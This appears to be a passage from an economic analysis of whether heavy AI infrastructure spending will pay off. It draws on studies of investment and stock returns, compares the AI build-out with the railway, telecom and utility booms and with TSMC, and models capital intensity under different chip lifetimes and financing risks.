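Research on thousands of companies suggests that heavy investment is followed by poor returns more often than by success like TSMC's. In *Capital Investments and Stock Returns* (2004), Titman, Wei and Xie studied American companies from 1973 to 1996. They compared each company's capital expenditure, as a share of sales, with its average over the previous three years. A company that usually spent 10% of its sales and then spent 25% would be 150% above its average.

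Titman and colleagues then sorted the companies into five groups by this score. Shares in the group that had cut investment most earned about 2% a year more than shares in the group that had raised it most, after adjusting for company size and other characteristics. The gap was larger among companies with plenty of cash and little debt, like most of the large cloud companies at the start of the AI boom. The researchers suggested that managers of such companies tend to overexpand and that investors are slow to notice. The pattern disappeared in the years when hostile takeovers were common and managers had more to fear from wasting money.

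Cooper, Gulen and Schill (2008) found a much larger effect in *Asset Growth and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*. They sorted American companies outside finance by growth in total assets, which include cash, inventory and acquired businesses as well as equipment. Between 1968 and 2003, stocks of the slowest-growing tenth returned about 20 percentage points a year more than those of the fastest-growing tenth when every company counted equally, and about 13 points more when large companies counted for more.

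Later work has weakened the case for applying these results to Amazon or Alphabet:

- **Company size.** Fama and French (2008), in *Dissecting Anomalies*, found the asset-growth effect among small companies but not among big ones. Cooper and colleagues had found it among large companies too, so the disagreement is partly about method.
- **Publication.** McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 patterns of this kind. On average, the extra returns were 58% lower after researchers had published them, partly because investors began to trade on them.
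- **Cause.** Some economists think that lower returns lead to higher investment, rather than the other way round. If investors accept 8% a year instead of 10%, more projects are worth building. Their later returns will then be lower even if nobody has made a mistake.

Evidence on whole industries is also mixed. Wang and Chen cite research showing that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but does not necessarily lead to lower average returns. Together, the studies are a reason to doubt that heavy spending will pay off, but we can't use them to predict which companies will waste their money.

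### Where AI fits

The four industries had quite different results:

| | Capital intensity during the build-out | Capital intensity later | Life of the main assets | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 523% (1847) | 42% (1857) | Generations for routes and tunnels | Passengers and businesses |
| American telecoms | 35% (2000) | 16% (2005) | Decades for fiber | Customers and internet companies |
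| American electric utilities | About 90% (1907–1912) | About 43% (1912–1917), 40% at Duke Energy in 2024 | Often 30–50 years | Customers, with steady returns for shareholders |
| TSMC | 50% (2011) | 53% (2021) | Five years or less in the accounts, often longer in use | Shareholders |

Railways and telecom companies could cut their spending sharply because they had more capacity than they needed, and that capacity was long-lasting. Utilities and TSMC also had years of lower spending, but they invested heavily over the long run because demand kept growing. TSMC also had to keep buying new machines.

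AI has both kinds of asset. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion goes on computing equipment and $2.6 billion on the building and its power supply. Suppose the building and power supply last 25 years, k is 1.5 as at AWS, and growth has stopped. Capital intensity then depends almost entirely on how long the computing equipment lasts:

| Life of the computing equipment | Replacement spending each year | Capital intensity without growth |
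|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1.97 billion | 36% |
| 6 years | $1.04 billion | 19% |
| 25 years, as long as the building | $0.33 billion | 6% |

If its equipment lasts six years, an AI company's capital intensity would end up slightly above that of American telecoms in 2005. If the equipment lasts three years, the company would be about as capital-intensive as TSMC usually is, but without TSMC's growth. Both levels are far below AWS's 111% in the third quarter of 2026. Capital intensity is therefore likely to fall sharply when AI growth slows, but it is unlikely to return to the 3–4% of the old software companies.

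The short life of chips also makes overbuilding riskier. Suppose a telecom company lays 16 times as much fiber as its customers need, and traffic doubles every year. The network would be full after four years, and the fiber would be almost as good as new. If a cloud company made the same mistake with six-year chips, two thirds of their life would be gone by the time it needed them all. The building and the power connection would keep their value, but they account for only about a third of the cost.

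Kshirsagar warns in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that society may be left with less of value after an AI crash than after earlier ones. Investors lost money in the railway, electricity and telecom booms, but the public kept useful infrastructure. An AI crash would leave behind power connections, buildings and downloadable models, but most of the chips would soon be out of date. For now, AI companies can't get enough chips to serve their customers, unlike the telecom companies of 2000, which had too much capacity.

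A company can wait for demand only if it can pay its lenders in the meantime. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that capital expenditure is now higher relative to depreciation than at the peak of the dot-com boom, but that financing is not yet as fragile as it was then. Large American companies entered the AI boom with plenty of cash. In 2021, companies in the S&P 500 held cash equal to 3.3 times their yearly capital expenditure, about three times the ratio at the dot-com peak.

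That cushion has been shrinking, and S&P Global thinks the main danger is a shift to borrowing before it is clear that the investments will pay off. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that leases, joint ventures and private loans already finance a growing share of the data centers. Some of these debts run for many years, and their repayment depends on a few tenants. If a tenant left after six years, the lenders would still have a building with a power connection, but whoever took it over would probably have to buy new chips.
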